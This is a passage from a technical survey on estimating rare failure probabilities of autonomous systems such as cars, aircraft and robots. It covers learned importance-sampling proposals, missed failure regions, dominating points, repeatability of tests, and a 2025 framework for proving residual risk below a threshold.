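The method, called SPAIS, never has to model a whole sequence of disturbances at once. It treats the tested system as a black box and needs no gradients from the simulator.

Training starts with a network that imitates the nominal disturbances and a set of N simulated runs. Each round then has four steps:

1. Simulate N new runs with the current network, and store every outcome and weight.
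2. Multiply each weight by a smooth score between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 for failures and falls quickly as the safety margin grows.
3. Let each new run replace an old one with probability min(1, a′/a), where a′ and a are the scores from step 2 for the new and old runs.
4. Adjust the network so that the disturbances in the updated set become more probable.

The program can learn from the smooth score before it has seen a failure. At the end, it averages the weighted results of all stored runs, including those from early rounds.

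The researchers tested the method on four simulated systems, using ten trials of 50,000 runs each. They took the true probabilities from 10 million plain runs. The last four columns give the average size of the relative error.

| System | Random inputs per run | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 20 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
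| Car approaching a pedestrian | 500 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 1,200 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

SPAIS had an acceleration factor of about 200 for the pendulum and between 12 and 22 for the other three systems, measured against the theoretical error of 50,000 plain runs. These factors include the training runs, which many published acceleration factors leave out.

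The F-16 result is notable because a product of 200 weight factors should be very unstable. The trained network avoids this partly by concentrating on the moment just before the aircraft starts to pull up, when it increases the error in the measured roll angle and delays the manoeuvre. The cross-entropy baseline could not do this because it used the same disturbance distribution in every state. In the pendulum test, it pushed in only one direction and missed the falls to the other side, and its estimate was about half the true probability.

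SPAIS has no nominal share, so nothing limits its weights. An analyst could add one after training by choosing at the start of each run, with probability λ, to use the learned proposal throughout, and otherwise using the nominal distribution. If w is the product above, the weight under this mixture is

1/(λ/w + 1 − λ).

The importance weight never exceeds 1/(1 − λ), however many steps the run has. The 2021 driving test instead applied the mixture at each critical moment, so the upper limit on the weight grew with the number of such moments. For a proof, the analyst would also fix the network and then draw a new sample, because each round of training depends on the runs before it.

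### Diffusion models

A normal distribution at each step may still be too simple for failures that take several very different forms. *Diffusion models*, the neural networks behind many image generators, can represent more complicated distributions. During training, the program gradually adds noise to examples until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse the process. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) introduced DiFS, a method that uses such a network to generate whole sequences of disturbances.

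The network takes noise and a target safety margin as input. Training begins with disturbances from the nominal distribution. In each round, the program gives the network target margins between the current level and failure, generates disturbance sequences (typically 10,000), and simulates them to find their actual margins. It then lowers the level to the margin that the worst 30% or 50% reach, adds the new runs to its data, and retrains the network on the more dangerous runs. Training ends when the level reaches failure.

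The most demanding test was a simulated lunar lander with 400 random inputs and a failure probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. Collecting reference failures took two billion plain runs, or 520 days on a single processor core. After DiFS was trained on 100,000 runs, 67% of the sequences it generated led to failure. Its coverage, the share of reference failures with a generated failure nearby, was 88%. The cross-entropy method found no failures. A reinforcement-learning search for the most probable failure produced failures in 91% of its runs, but its coverage was only 3%. For the F-16, with 1,200 random inputs and a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, DiFS reached 98% coverage, compared with 34% for the cross-entropy method.

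DiFS made the lander's failures more than a million times as frequent, but this is not an acceleration factor because the researchers did not compute importance weights or estimate a failure probability. To do so, they would need the density of each generated sequence, which is much harder to calculate for a diffusion model than for a flow or a normal distribution. Engineers can therefore use the method to find out how a system fails, but not to estimate how often it does.

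*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found a similar advantage in traffic scenarios. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method drew too few failures from two regions and too many from a third that was rare in reality. The diffusion model's samples had a higher failure rate in all but one scenario.

### Drones, legged robots and manipulators

Few published studies use learned proposals to estimate how often a drone, legged robot or manipulator fails. Most of the aerospace examples above are standard simulation problems rather than tests of a product. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a learned surrogate to find failure-prone starting states and a defensive mixture to bound the failure probability. Studies of legged robots and manipulators mainly use such techniques to improve training.

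The broadest example is by He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. They studied a four-legged Go2 robot in simulation, simulated and real robot arms, and vision-language-action policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A small network learns from past runs to score the risk of each candidate scenario. For the walking robot, the candidates are 10,000 patches of terrain, and for one of the arms they are 1,331 possible pushes. The program draws scenarios from a mixture,

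q(x) = (1 − ε) × (risk of x)/(total risk) + ε/(number of candidates),

which is a defensive mixture if every candidate is equally likely in operation. It uses the selected scenarios to train a specialist policy, which takes control of the robot when the same network's risk score is above a set limit.

Failure rates fell by 59–67% for walking and manipulation, and by 8–25% on the vision-language-action benchmarks. These figures measure how much the robots improved, not how precisely their safety was estimated. During training, the program resamples scenarios in proportion to their importance weights, which only approximately restores their natural frequencies. For evaluation, the researchers use the ordinary unbiased estimator when they have recorded the proposal probabilities.

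In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) also direct training towards rare failures. Their network predicts the future safety cost of different terrains and disturbances, and the robot practises more often on those with a high predicted cost. They tested this in two production walking systems, but they aimed to make walking more reliable, not to estimate the remaining risk.

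There may be few studies partly because many robots still fail often enough for plain sampling to work, as it does for manipulators at a threshold of 10⁻⁴ per item. Learned proposals will matter more if these robots become reliable enough for much lower thresholds, or if each test takes much longer.

Researchers now study the same estimation problem for language-model agents, whose random choices can cause a rare harmful action. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues use deliberately unsafe versions of a model as proposals and need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) learn a proposal by changing the model's parameters. In the tests that were easiest to verify, they report an average efficiency gain of more than 800-fold for events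 with probabilities below 10⁻⁷.

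## Unbiased estimates that are usually too low: the problem of missed failures

An importance-sampling estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every kind of failure. This means that the average estimate over many repetitions of the same study would equal the true failure probability. But a manufacturer normally runs one study, and its estimate can be far too low.

In the worked example, the car failed only in the hard class of cut-ins, with a total probability of 10⁻⁶. Suppose an unknown fault also makes it lose track of vans that cut in slowly at one particular, comfortable distance, and hit them. These encounters belong to the ordinary class and make up 10⁻⁶ of operation, so the true failure probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶.

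The engineers use the same half-and-half defensive mixture as before. A hidden failure then has probability 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ per run and a weight of 2. The expected number in 20,000 runs is

20,000 × 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.01.

About 99% of studies therefore contain no hidden failure. In these, the engineers see about 100 failures among the hard cut-ins and report half the true risk. Nearly all the other studies contain one hidden failure, which adds 2/20,000 = 10⁻⁴ to the estimate.

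| Hidden failures in the test | Share of studies | Typical estimate | Reported relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 10% |
| One | 0.99% | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 99% |
| Two or more | 0.005% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ or more | 70% or less |

The average over all studies equals the true value, 2 × 10⁻⁶, but hardly any single study comes close to it. The typical 95% interval runs from 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, and the true value lies ten reported standard errors above the estimate. If the threshold θ were 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, this car would be unsafe, but it would pass in about 99% of studies.

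The usual checks do not reveal the problem. The average weight over all runs is close to 1, and the 100 observed failures have equal weights. But the true relative error of the study is 500%, because half the failures in operation now have a weight of 2 and the average failure weight w̄ rises from 0.0002 to about 1. This also removes the acceleration, because a true relative error of 10% now requires 50 million runs, as many as with plain sampling. The engineers estimate the variance from the same runs, which do not include the failures that would raise it. The reported relative error could not reach 500% in any case. When outcomes are never negative, it is at most 100%, reached when a single run contributes the whole total.

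The defensive half of the test limits the weight of a hidden failure but doesn't make the failure easier to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the engineers need 6 million weighted runs, compared with 3 million plain ones. If they drew only hard scenarios, the hidden failure could never occur and the estimate would be biased, but they would not notice the difference in 99 studies out of 100.

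The proof of unbiasedness also assumes that the engineers fix the number of runs in advance. The Michigan driving tests stopped when the reported error fell below a target. With a 10% target, about 99% of studies in the example would stop near 20,000 runs with an estimate of 10⁻⁶. In the other 1%, a hidden failure would appear before that point, and its large weight would prolong the test, typically to tens of millions of runs. The average over all studies would be only about 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, so this stopping rule makes the estimator biased.

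### Counterexamples from large-deviations theory

Large-deviations theory describes how fast the probability of an event shrinks as the event becomes more extreme, and the most likely way for it to happen. It suggests constructing a proposal by finding the most likely way to fail and tilting the distribution towards it. In many settings this reduces the variance by orders of magnitude. However, *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) gives examples in which this method provably performs badly, sometimes worse than plain sampling.

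One of them concerns a sum of independent random steps. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) later re-examined it in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*. Each step is a normal variable with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, minus an exponential variable with mean 1. The rare event is that the average step is at least 1.5 or at most −1.5. Since the steps average 0.5, the upper limit is much easier to reach, and the recipe tilts every step upwards.

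With ten steps, a run that still ends below the lower limit has a weight of at least 6 million. Such a run occurs less than once in 90 billion runs, but the variance includes its squared weight. As the number of steps grows, these runs become ever less likely, while the variance of the tilted estimator grows without limit. Tilting in both directions solves this problem. Chan and Lai (2007), in *Efficient Importance Sampling for Monte Carlo Evaluation of Exceedance Probabilities*, responded to the counterexamples with mixtures of tilted distributions.

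### Dominating points

*Dominating points* show how many tilted distributions such a mixture needs. Suppose the random inputs are independent standard normal variables, so that the average scenario lies at the origin and scenarios become less probable with distance from it. The most probable failure is the one nearest the origin. If a is that failure, and the proposal is the nominal distribution with its mean moved to a, the weight of a scenario x is

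w(x) = e^(−|a|²/2) × e^(−a·(x − a)).

Consider the plane through a that is perpendicular to the line from the origin to a. For every failure on the plane or beyond it, a·(x − a) is zero or positive, so the failure's weight is at most e^(−|a|²/2), which is tiny when a is far from the origin. On the near side, a·(x − a) is negative, and a failure can have an enormous weight.

A dominating set is a collection of points such that every failure lies on or beyond the plane of at least one of them, and none of them can be left out. Each dominating point is the most probable failure in its own part of the failure set. A mixture with one shifted normal distribution for each point keeps the weights of all failures small, as long as no component's share is too small.

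*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses what happens when the mixture leaves out a failure region. In its example, a failure occurs when a standard normal variable is above γ or below −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3, and the proposal is centred only on γ. The paper proves that the true relative error grows exponentially with γ. Yet a test with a moderate number of samples very probably returns an estimate close to the probability of the upper tail alone, with a reported error that looks normal.

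With γ = 4 and k = 1, the two tails are equally likely and the true probability is 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. A run lands in the lower tail with probability 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ and then has a weight of at least 26 billion. A test of a million runs will almost certainly return 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a reported relative error of 0.2%. The variance formula gives a true relative error of more than 3 million per cent.

For a black-box system, nobody knows how many dominating points there are. The cross-entropy method can miss some, as it did in the pendulum test, unless its family of proposals is flexible enough and the search converges. Splitting relies on random changes to carry scenarios from one failure region to another. A later version of the framework, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), repeats the warning that diagnostics may not detect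 the resulting underestimate.

### Enclosing the failure set

Since a search can always miss some failures, Arief and colleagues' method, Deep-PrAE, estimates the probability of a larger set that is certain to contain every failure. The probability of this set, called an *outer approximation*, is an upper bound on the failure probability.

To be certain, they need an assumption about the shape of the failure set, which they call orthogonal monotonicity. All variables are measured so that larger values are more dangerous. If a scenario fails, every scenario that is at least as extreme in all variables must fail as well. It follows that if a scenario is harmless, so is every scenario in the rectangular box between it and the origin. The method uses these boxes as follows:

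1. Draw a first sample with any search method, such as cross-entropy or splitting, and simulate it.
2. Form the box of every harmless scenario. Everything outside all the boxes counts as a possible failure.
3. Train a neural network to separate failures from harmless scenarios, then make its criterion stricter until everything it classifies as harmless lies inside the boxes.
4. Find the most probable point in the network's failure set, then the most probable one not yet covered by the first point's plane, and so on until the planes cover the whole set.
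5. Sample from a mixture of normal distributions centred on these points, and add up the weights of all draws that the network classifies as failures.

The bound is valid without the neural network, since the boxes alone enclose all failures. But the outline of the boxes has many corners, and each corner may add a dominating point, which means another component that wastes runs. The network's boundary is smoother, and because it consists of flat pieces, an optimisation program can find all its dominating points. The last step needs only the network's classification and no further simulator runs.

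Arief and colleagues call the resulting guarantee a *relaxed efficiency certificate*. An ordinary efficiency certificate requires the estimate to be within a chosen relative tolerance ε of the true probability p, except with probability δ. The relaxed one limits only errors on the dangerous side:

P(p̂ < (1 − ε)p) ≤ δ.

The number of runs this takes grows only as a power of ln(1/p). The constants in that growth rate are unknown, so engineers cannot use it to calculate how many runs a proof requires.

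The first experiment had two normal variables and a failure set with two dominating points. The failure probabilities were extremely small (4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ in one setting). Cross-entropy with a single normal distribution found only one of these points, and its estimates were about 50% too low, although its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. Cross-entropy with a mixture of two normal distributions worked well, which suggests that the problem was the family of proposals. Deep-PrAE started from the samples of the poor cross-entropy search, but its upper and lower bounds still enclosed the true probability. The upper bound from the boxes alone was also valid, but up to a hundred times higher than the one from the network.

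The second experiment was a car-following test in which a human driver made 15 random changes of acceleration over 60 seconds. The boxes had 5,644 dominating points and the network's set had 42. Arief and colleagues reported that 1,000 runs, or about 400 seconds of computing, gave the bounds a relative error of about 1%, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling. The 1% measures how precisely they estimated the probability of the learned set. It doesn't include the difference between that probability and the actual crash probability, and they had no true value to compare with in this test.

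An inaccurate network leaves the bound valid but can make it much higher, so a safe car may fail the test. The theoretical limit on this excess includes a term that shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the size of the first sample and d is the number of variables. With 15 variables, halving that term requires about 33,000 times as many runs.

Monotonicity is a strong assumption for a vehicle. In the typical car-following crash described earlier, more acceleration by the lead car is dangerous at the start and helpful at the end, and the turning point can vary from crash to crash. Arief and colleagues describe their driving task as only close to monotone, and suggest a network might learn to convert other tasks into a monotone form. They also assume normally distributed inputs, but expect the method to extend to other distributions without heavy tails.

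The assumption also rules out the hidden failure in the cut-in example. If the car copes with a faster cut-in at a shorter distance, the method treats all gentler cut-ins as harmless, including the ones in which the car loses track of the van. Deep-PrAE can protect engineers who know which direction is dangerous but have missed part of the boundary, though not from a fault in the middle of ordinary operation.

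### When a missed region does not matter

A missing dominating point always makes the variance alarmingly large, but it may have no practical effect. If the lower tail in the one-variable example begins at −8 instead of −4, it contains only 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of all failures. According to the variance formula, a relative error of 10% then requires 28 trillion runs. In practice about 450 are enough, because runs almost never land in the lower tail and missing it lowers the estimate by a negligible amount.

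Bai and colleagues argue that variance is too strict a criterion in such cases. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees a given accuracy if the variance is small enough, but a large variance does not imply that most estimates are poor. They therefore propose *probabilistic efficiency*, which requires the estimate to be close to the truth with high probability after a moderate number of runs.

Their basic result divides the failures into a covered part with nominal probability p₁ and a missed part with nominal probability p₂. Let q₂ be the chance that a run from the proposal lands in the missed part, and V₁ the variance per run when only covered failures count. Then, except with probability δ, the relative error is at most

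√(V₁/(n p₁² (δ − n q₂))) + p₂/p.

The chance that any of the n runs lands in the missed part is at most nq₂. If none does, the result is an estimate of p₁, and Chebyshev's inequality applies to the p₁ part alone. The estimate is therefore good if both nq₂ and p₂/p are close to zero. In the cut-in example, nq₂ is small enough at 0.01, but p₂/p is too large at one half.

Bai and colleagues used this to prove that, in a standard large-deviations setting, tilting towards the single most probable dominating point is enough as the event becomes rarer. The other regions lose probability exponentially faster, so their contribution soon becomes negligible. If several points tie for most probable, the proposal has to include all of them.

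They tested this on three problems. In Glasserman and Wang's sum, tilting in one direction gave nearly the same estimates as tilting in both. The missed failures made up 0.8% of the total for 10 steps and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ for 100. The second problem, whether a ten-step random walk ever crosses a limit, has ten dominating points. At the rarest setting, a proposal using one of them gave (9.15 ± 0.52) × 10⁻⁸ and a proposal using all ten gave (9.23 ± 1.12) × 10⁻⁸.

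The third was the probability that random noise in 784 pixels makes a neural network misread a handwritten digit. Finding the first 100 dominating points took a week of computing, and there may have been many more. Proposals that used between 1 and 41 of these points gave almost the same estimates, which agreed with plain sampling wherever its 10 million runs produced a result. Adding points tended to widen the confidence interval.

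The random walk shows why such results may not carry over to a vehicle. Failures not covered by the main point's plane made up 15% to 26% of the total, too many to neglect. The one-point proposal worked because its runs regularly landed among these failures with tolerable weights. At most about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the risk lay in regions where the weights would have been large enough to ruin the estimate. In the cut-in example, by contrast, the hidden failure is far from the hard cut-ins.

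Bai and colleagues present their criterion as a complement to the variance when finding every dominating point is infeasible, and they consider the older criteria safer where they can be met. The confidence intervals from an incomplete proposal are valid only if the number of runs is not too large, since a longer test will eventually reach the missed regions. The theorem also requires that the included points are the most probable ones, but for a black-box vehicle, engineers know only the most probable failure they have found. A weaker version of the criterion requires only the right order of magnitude, so an estimate of half the true risk could satisfy it. That may be enough for an engineering study, but not for a proof with a fixed threshold.

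Good proposals are hard to choose, so theorists have also begun to study how estimators behave when the proposal is not optimal, as Choi and Glynn (2025) do in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*.

### Do repeated tests agree?

A regulator might repeat a test to see whether the result holds. Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024), in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, did this with the 2021 highway test, whose code is public. A hundred repetitions with the same simulated car gave a hundred different risk estimates. The tests also varied in length, and the longest took nearly 90,000 runs. For two worse driving programs, the longest test took about 4,000 runs. Nobody could have predicted these lengths, which is awkward for an official testing programme.

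Capito and colleagues call a test *repeatable* if any two executions give exactly the same answer with probability at least 1 − β. A repeatable test is *reliable* if the number of runs also stays below a fixed limit for every system in the programme. Their algorithm uses a result of Chatterjee and Diaconis to calculate the number of runs in advance from the divergence between the nominal and proposal distributions. It then divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and reports the midpoint of the one that contains the estimate. Each interval is 2τ/(1 + β) wide, where τ is the permitted error, and a random offset shared by all testers sets the boundaries.

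The researchers tested the method on an inverted pendulum that receives a push and on Rabbit, a two-legged robot model that walks under a varying frontal force. Estimates were identical across 100 repetitions of 145,800 runs each for each of three pendulum controllers, and across 35 repetitions of 10,939 runs each for each of two Rabbit controllers. With the usual stopping rule, the estimates varied between repetitions. The researchers compared each of these 35 estimates for one Rabbit controller with each of the 35 for the other, and 35 of the 1,225 pairs ranked the controllers in the opposite order from the rest.

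Defenders of importance sampling can reasonably reply that a random test should give slightly different numbers each time, and that its confidence interval indicates how much they vary. Capito and colleagues acknowledge that the average of the 100 ordinary pendulum estimates was close to the true risk, although they point out that a testing programme would run the test only once. Two estimates that differ by less than their error bars do not establish a ranking, so a tester who reports the intervals need not get the order wrong. Plain sampling also takes longer to reach a given relative error when the system is safer.

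The identical answers come from coarse rounding. With τ = 0.1 and β = 0.4, the pendulum's risk could take only about seven values between 0 and 1, and with τ = 0.2, Rabbit's could take about four. A car that fails once in a hundred scenarios and one that fails once in a million would usually receive the same result. Capito and colleagues also describe a simpler version whose number of runs does not depend on the proposal. With τ = 10⁻⁷, β = 0.4 and a 1% chance of a larger error, its formula gives about 7 × 10¹⁵ runs. The main algorithm's accuracy guarantee also has a gap because it relies on an inequality for outcomes between 0 and 1, and a weighted outcome can exceed 1.

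Agreement between repeated tests is weak evidence that nothing is missing. In the cut-in example, 99 studies out of 100 agree closely on half the true risk. If a regulator orders 100 repetitions, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains a hidden failure. Otherwise, at least one study reports about fifty times the true risk, and the regulator has to decide whether that result is a discovery or an outlier. Discarding any such result as an outlier would leave studies that agree on half the true risk.

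## The 2025 proof framework and the one error that re-weighting reduces

Even a weighted test that misses no failures shows only how often a simulated car fails in simulated traffic, while the safety claim is about a real car on real roads. The framework that He and colleagues call provable probabilistic safety connects the two by giving a condition under which a test result, together with bounds on several errors, proves that the residual risk R is below the threshold θ.

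### From the simulator to the road

Let p be the failure probability of the simulated car in simulated traffic, as before, and p̂ the estimate of it. Let R′ be the failure probability that the real car would have in the simulated traffic. Nobody can measure R′ directly, but it separates errors in modelling the car from errors in modelling its surroundings:

R = p̂ + (p − p̂) + (R′ − p) + (R − R′).

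The equation is always true, because everything on the right except R cancels. The three brackets are the errors:

- p − p̂ is the *sampling error*, which arises because the test has a limited number of runs.
- R′ − p is the *system-model error*. It is positive if, for example, the real brakes respond later than the simulated ones.
- R − R′ is the *environment-model error*. It is positive if real vans cut in more sharply than simulated ones.

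The engineers do not know these errors, so He and colleagues replace each one by its absolute size. The sum can then only grow, which gives the condition

p̂ + |p − p̂| + |R′ − p| + |R − R′| < θ.

If this holds, R is below θ. In practice the engineers put an upper bound in place of each error.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A simulator with brakes that are too good and vans that are too aggressive may give nearly the right answer because the two errors offset each other, but the condition adds them together. It also counts errors that overestimate risk, although a safety claim needs protection only against underestimates. Engineers who can show that their simulated vans are more dangerous than real ones could therefore set the environment-model error to zero.

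An invented error budget for the cut-in example shows how the error terms trade off against each other. The threshold is 2 × 10⁻⁶ and the test estimate is 10⁻⁶. The run counts use a normal approximation at 95% confidence.

| | Good traffic model | Poorer traffic model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate p̂ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Bound on system-model error | 0.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Bound on environment-model error | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
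| Left for sampling error | 0.2 × 10⁻⁶ | nothing |
| Runs with plain sampling | 96 million | no number is enough |
| Runs with the half-and-half mixture | 19,000 | no number is enough |

Importance sampling makes an impractical test easy when the proof uses the good traffic model, but with the poorer model, the error already exceeds the total allowed before the first run.

Importance sampling cannot help there because the two model errors do not depend on how the engineers sample. Let φ stand for the behaviour of the real car and π for that of its real surroundings, and let φ̂ and π̂ be their simulated versions. The model errors are then

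R′ − p = ∫ f(x) [p(x; φ, π̂) − p(x; φ̂, π̂)] dx,
R − R′ = ∫ f(x) [p(x; φ, π) − p(x; φ, π̂)] dx.

Neither integral contains the number of runs, the proposal distribution or the weights. A better proposal brings p̂ closer to p with fewer runs, but p itself is a property of the simulator. At best, the money saved on computing can pay for track tests or traffic recordings that reduce the other two errors.

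### How the decomposition changed

He and colleagues first posted their work in June 2025 and revised it in July. In the July version, a scenario consisted only of what the surroundings do, and its probability did not depend on the car. The system-model error was the average of f(sᵢ) − f̂(sᵢ) over the tested scenarios, where f(s) is the outcome the real car would produce in scenario s and f̂(s) is the outcome the simulator computes. For the cut-in, this compares the real and the simulated car when the same van cuts in at the same distance.

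That comparison is incomplete if other drivers react. If a real car brakes late, the van's driver may speed up or swerve back, which changes the encounter. In a later version, He and colleagues let the probability of a scenario depend on both the car and its surroundings, as in the integrals above. A scenario must then include the car's own movements, because otherwise the system-model error would miss cases in which only the car's response differs.

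The change also clarifies the role of importance sampling. In the July version, the system-model error was an average over the sampled scenarios, so re-weighting could change its random fluctuations but not its long-run value. In the later version, the error is a fixed number that sampling does not affect.

The later version also divides the surroundings into two kinds of variables. Natural variables, such as the weather, hardly depend on the tested system, and engineers can model them from data. Adversarial variables, such as people's deliberate attempts to defeat a robot's safety measures, depend strongly on it. For these, He and colleagues propose assuming the worst behaviour that is reasonable given laws, regulations and expert knowledge. Engineers then don't need to estimate how often people behave badly, but the resulting risk estimate depends on what they consider reasonable.

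### A formula without a guarantee

For the sampling error, the July supplement uses the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. If σ is the standard deviation of a single result and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then

P(|p − p̂| > a) ≈ 2[1 − Φ(a√n/σ)].

Because rare failures make σ large compared with p, He and colleagues use importance sampling here to reduce the variance. In the weighted test, σ is the standard deviation of f(x)w(x). For the half-and-half mixture in the cut-in example, it is 0.000014, compared with 0.001 for plain sampling. The number of runs depends on σ², so the mixture reduces it by the same factor of about 5,000 as before.

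According to the supplement, the formula lacks "a guaranteed upper bound", but the main text of the same version describes the theorem as a simple way to bound the sampling error with a certain confidence. The supplement is right, because the central limit theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit and does not give the size of the discrepancy after 20,000 runs. The engineers also have to estimate σ from the same runs.

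The formula can greatly understate the chance of a large error, as it does with the hidden fault described earlier, which makes the car lose track of some slow cut-ins. A typical test of 20,000 runs gives a risk estimate of about 10⁻⁶, half the true value, with a standard error of 10⁻⁷. With these values, the formula gives a chance of less than one in a million that the error exceeds 5 × 10⁻⁷, but nearly every test has an error that large. The framework therefore still needs a bound that is valid for the number of runs actually made.

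He and colleagues also mention extreme value theory, which extrapolates from near misses to crashes. It uses the post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. A negative value means a collision. Under certain conditions, the smallest of many such times follows a known family of distributions, so engineers can fit a member of that family to near misses and calculate the probability of a negative value. This requires no proposal distribution, but the conditions may not hold in practice, and errors in the fitted parameters carry over to the estimated crash probability. A car that tracks a van perfectly until suddenly losing track of it might also produce no near misses to extrapolate from.

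The later version also uses importance sampling to repeat the proof quickly enough to keep up with software updates. He and colleagues know of no effective solution for updates that anyone has put into practice. Re-weighting shortens only part of the work, because each new software version also needs new bounds on the system-model error.

### The safe region

He and colleagues do not want to rely on sampling alone. They choose a set of scenarios Ω, the *safe region*, in which engineers can prove mathematically that the car never fails. The original claim then splits into two:

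f(x) = 0 for every x in Ω, and
∫ f(x) p(x) dx < θ, taken over all x outside Ω.

Sampling is needed only for the scenarios outside Ω, which all go to the statistical test. The formal part can therefore leave out whatever is too difficult to prove, which a complete safety proof cannot do. For systems with many variables, the 2025 paper suggests first translating the scenarios into a description with fewer dimensions.

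Elementary mechanics is enough to show that some cut-ins are safe. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 30 metres per second, the car can brake at least as hard as the van, and it always reacts within half a second. If the van brakes to a standstill, the car needs at most the van's braking distance plus the 15 metres it covers before reacting. Any gap of more than 15 metres is therefore safe, however hard the van brakes.

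Let ρ be the *remaining share*, the nominal probability that a scenario lies outside Ω. If the engineers simulate only those scenarios, in the same relative proportions as in operation, their proposal density is

q(x) = p(x)/ρ outside Ω, and 0 inside.

The importance weight p(x)/q(x) is then ρ for every run. Sampling outside the safe region Ω is therefore a form of importance sampling in which the proposal comes from a formal proof instead of a search for failures. The estimate remains unbiased because Ω contains no failures.

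He and colleagues leave the weight ρ out of their main condition, which as printed averages f over runs outside Ω. In the cut-in example this average is 0.01, while the risk is 10⁻⁶. The inequality still holds, but its sampling error then includes the difference of nearly 0.01, which no number of runs would reduce. In the supplement they restore the factor, which they write as 1/α.

With the weight in place, every failure has the same weight, so w̄ = ρ. The earlier formula for the acceleration factor becomes

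(1 − p)/(ρ − p),

which is roughly 1/ρ as long as ρ is much larger than p. If the engineers prove all ordinary cut-ins safe and only the hard ones remain, ρ is 0.0001 and the gain is about 10,000. This is the same test as the one that drew only hard scenarios, with a proof in place of the assumption that ordinary ones are harmless.

| Share of operation proved safe | ρ | Runs for 10% relative error | Acceleration factor |
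|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 million | 1 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 10 million | 10 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1 million | 100 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 9,900 | about 10,000 |

Proving the easiest 90% of operation safe saves only a factor of 10. Most of the gain comes from the last percent, where the scenarios are closer to real danger and the proofs are likely to be harder.

The engineers can use importance sampling again inside the remaining region and multiply the two weights. If a second proposal makes failures ten times as frequent among the hard cut-ins and gives each failure the same weight of 0.1, each failure has a total weight of 0.0001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵. The test then needs only about 900 runs.

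The estimated risk is proportional to ρ, so a value of ρ that is 20% too low makes the estimate 20% too low. The proof by He and colleagues assumes that ρ is approximately the same in the simulator as on the road. Checking this requires a lot of traffic data. If one kind of cut-in made up 0.0001 of the 173,692 closing lane changes recorded in Michigan, the data would contain only about 17 examples of it, and ρ would have a relative error of 24%.

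A mistake in the formal proof is more dangerous, because the condition has no error term for failures inside Ω. The braking calculation assumes the car reacts within half a second, but the hidden fault breaks that assumption. Engineers who do not know about the fault will place the slow cut-ins in Ω and never simulate them, so every test will miss half the risk. The defensive mixture at least found a hidden failure in about one test in a hundred.

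He et al. assign violated assumptions to the residual risk, so an encounter in which the car loses track of the van lies outside Ω. This makes the formal statement correct, but the engineers must then include the probability of all such violations in ρ and be able to sample them in the test. They cannot do this for faults they have not thought of. The alternative is to prove that the actual detection software always finds the van in time, which is far harder than proving the mechanics.

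### Does the split reduce the error?

He and colleagues state as a theorem that the split reduces the overall error, but their two versions of the proof differ on which error falls. In the July version, the system-model error falls and the other two stay the same, while in the later version only the sampling error falls.

The later argument starts from the sound idea that n runs outside Ω provide about as much information as n/ρ runs drawn from the whole of operation, because about n of those would fall outside Ω anyway. In the cut-in example, 10,000 runs outside Ω replace about 100 million ordinary ones. He and colleagues then conclude that the larger sample must have the smaller error. The larger sample does give an estimate with lower variance, but in any particular pair of samples, the larger one can still have the larger error.

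Suppose one team makes a million plain runs of the cut-in test, with p = 10⁻⁶. It has a 37% chance of seeing exactly one failure, in which case its estimate is exactly right. A second team makes a million runs outside Ω and sees about 10,000 failures. Its estimate is typically off by only 1% of p, but exactly equals p in about one test in 250. The plain test's estimate is therefore closer to p in roughly 37% of such comparisons.

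The team that got lucky with plain sampling does not know it was lucky, and its standard error is about 100% of its estimate, so it could not use the result in a proof. The correct theorem is that the split reduces the variance of the estimate by a factor of at least 1/ρ, and a confidence bound depends on this variance, not on the error of one sample. The July version also contained this result, in a separate part comparing the variances of single runs with and without the split. The later, stronger claim about the error itself is false, but the framework does not depend on it.

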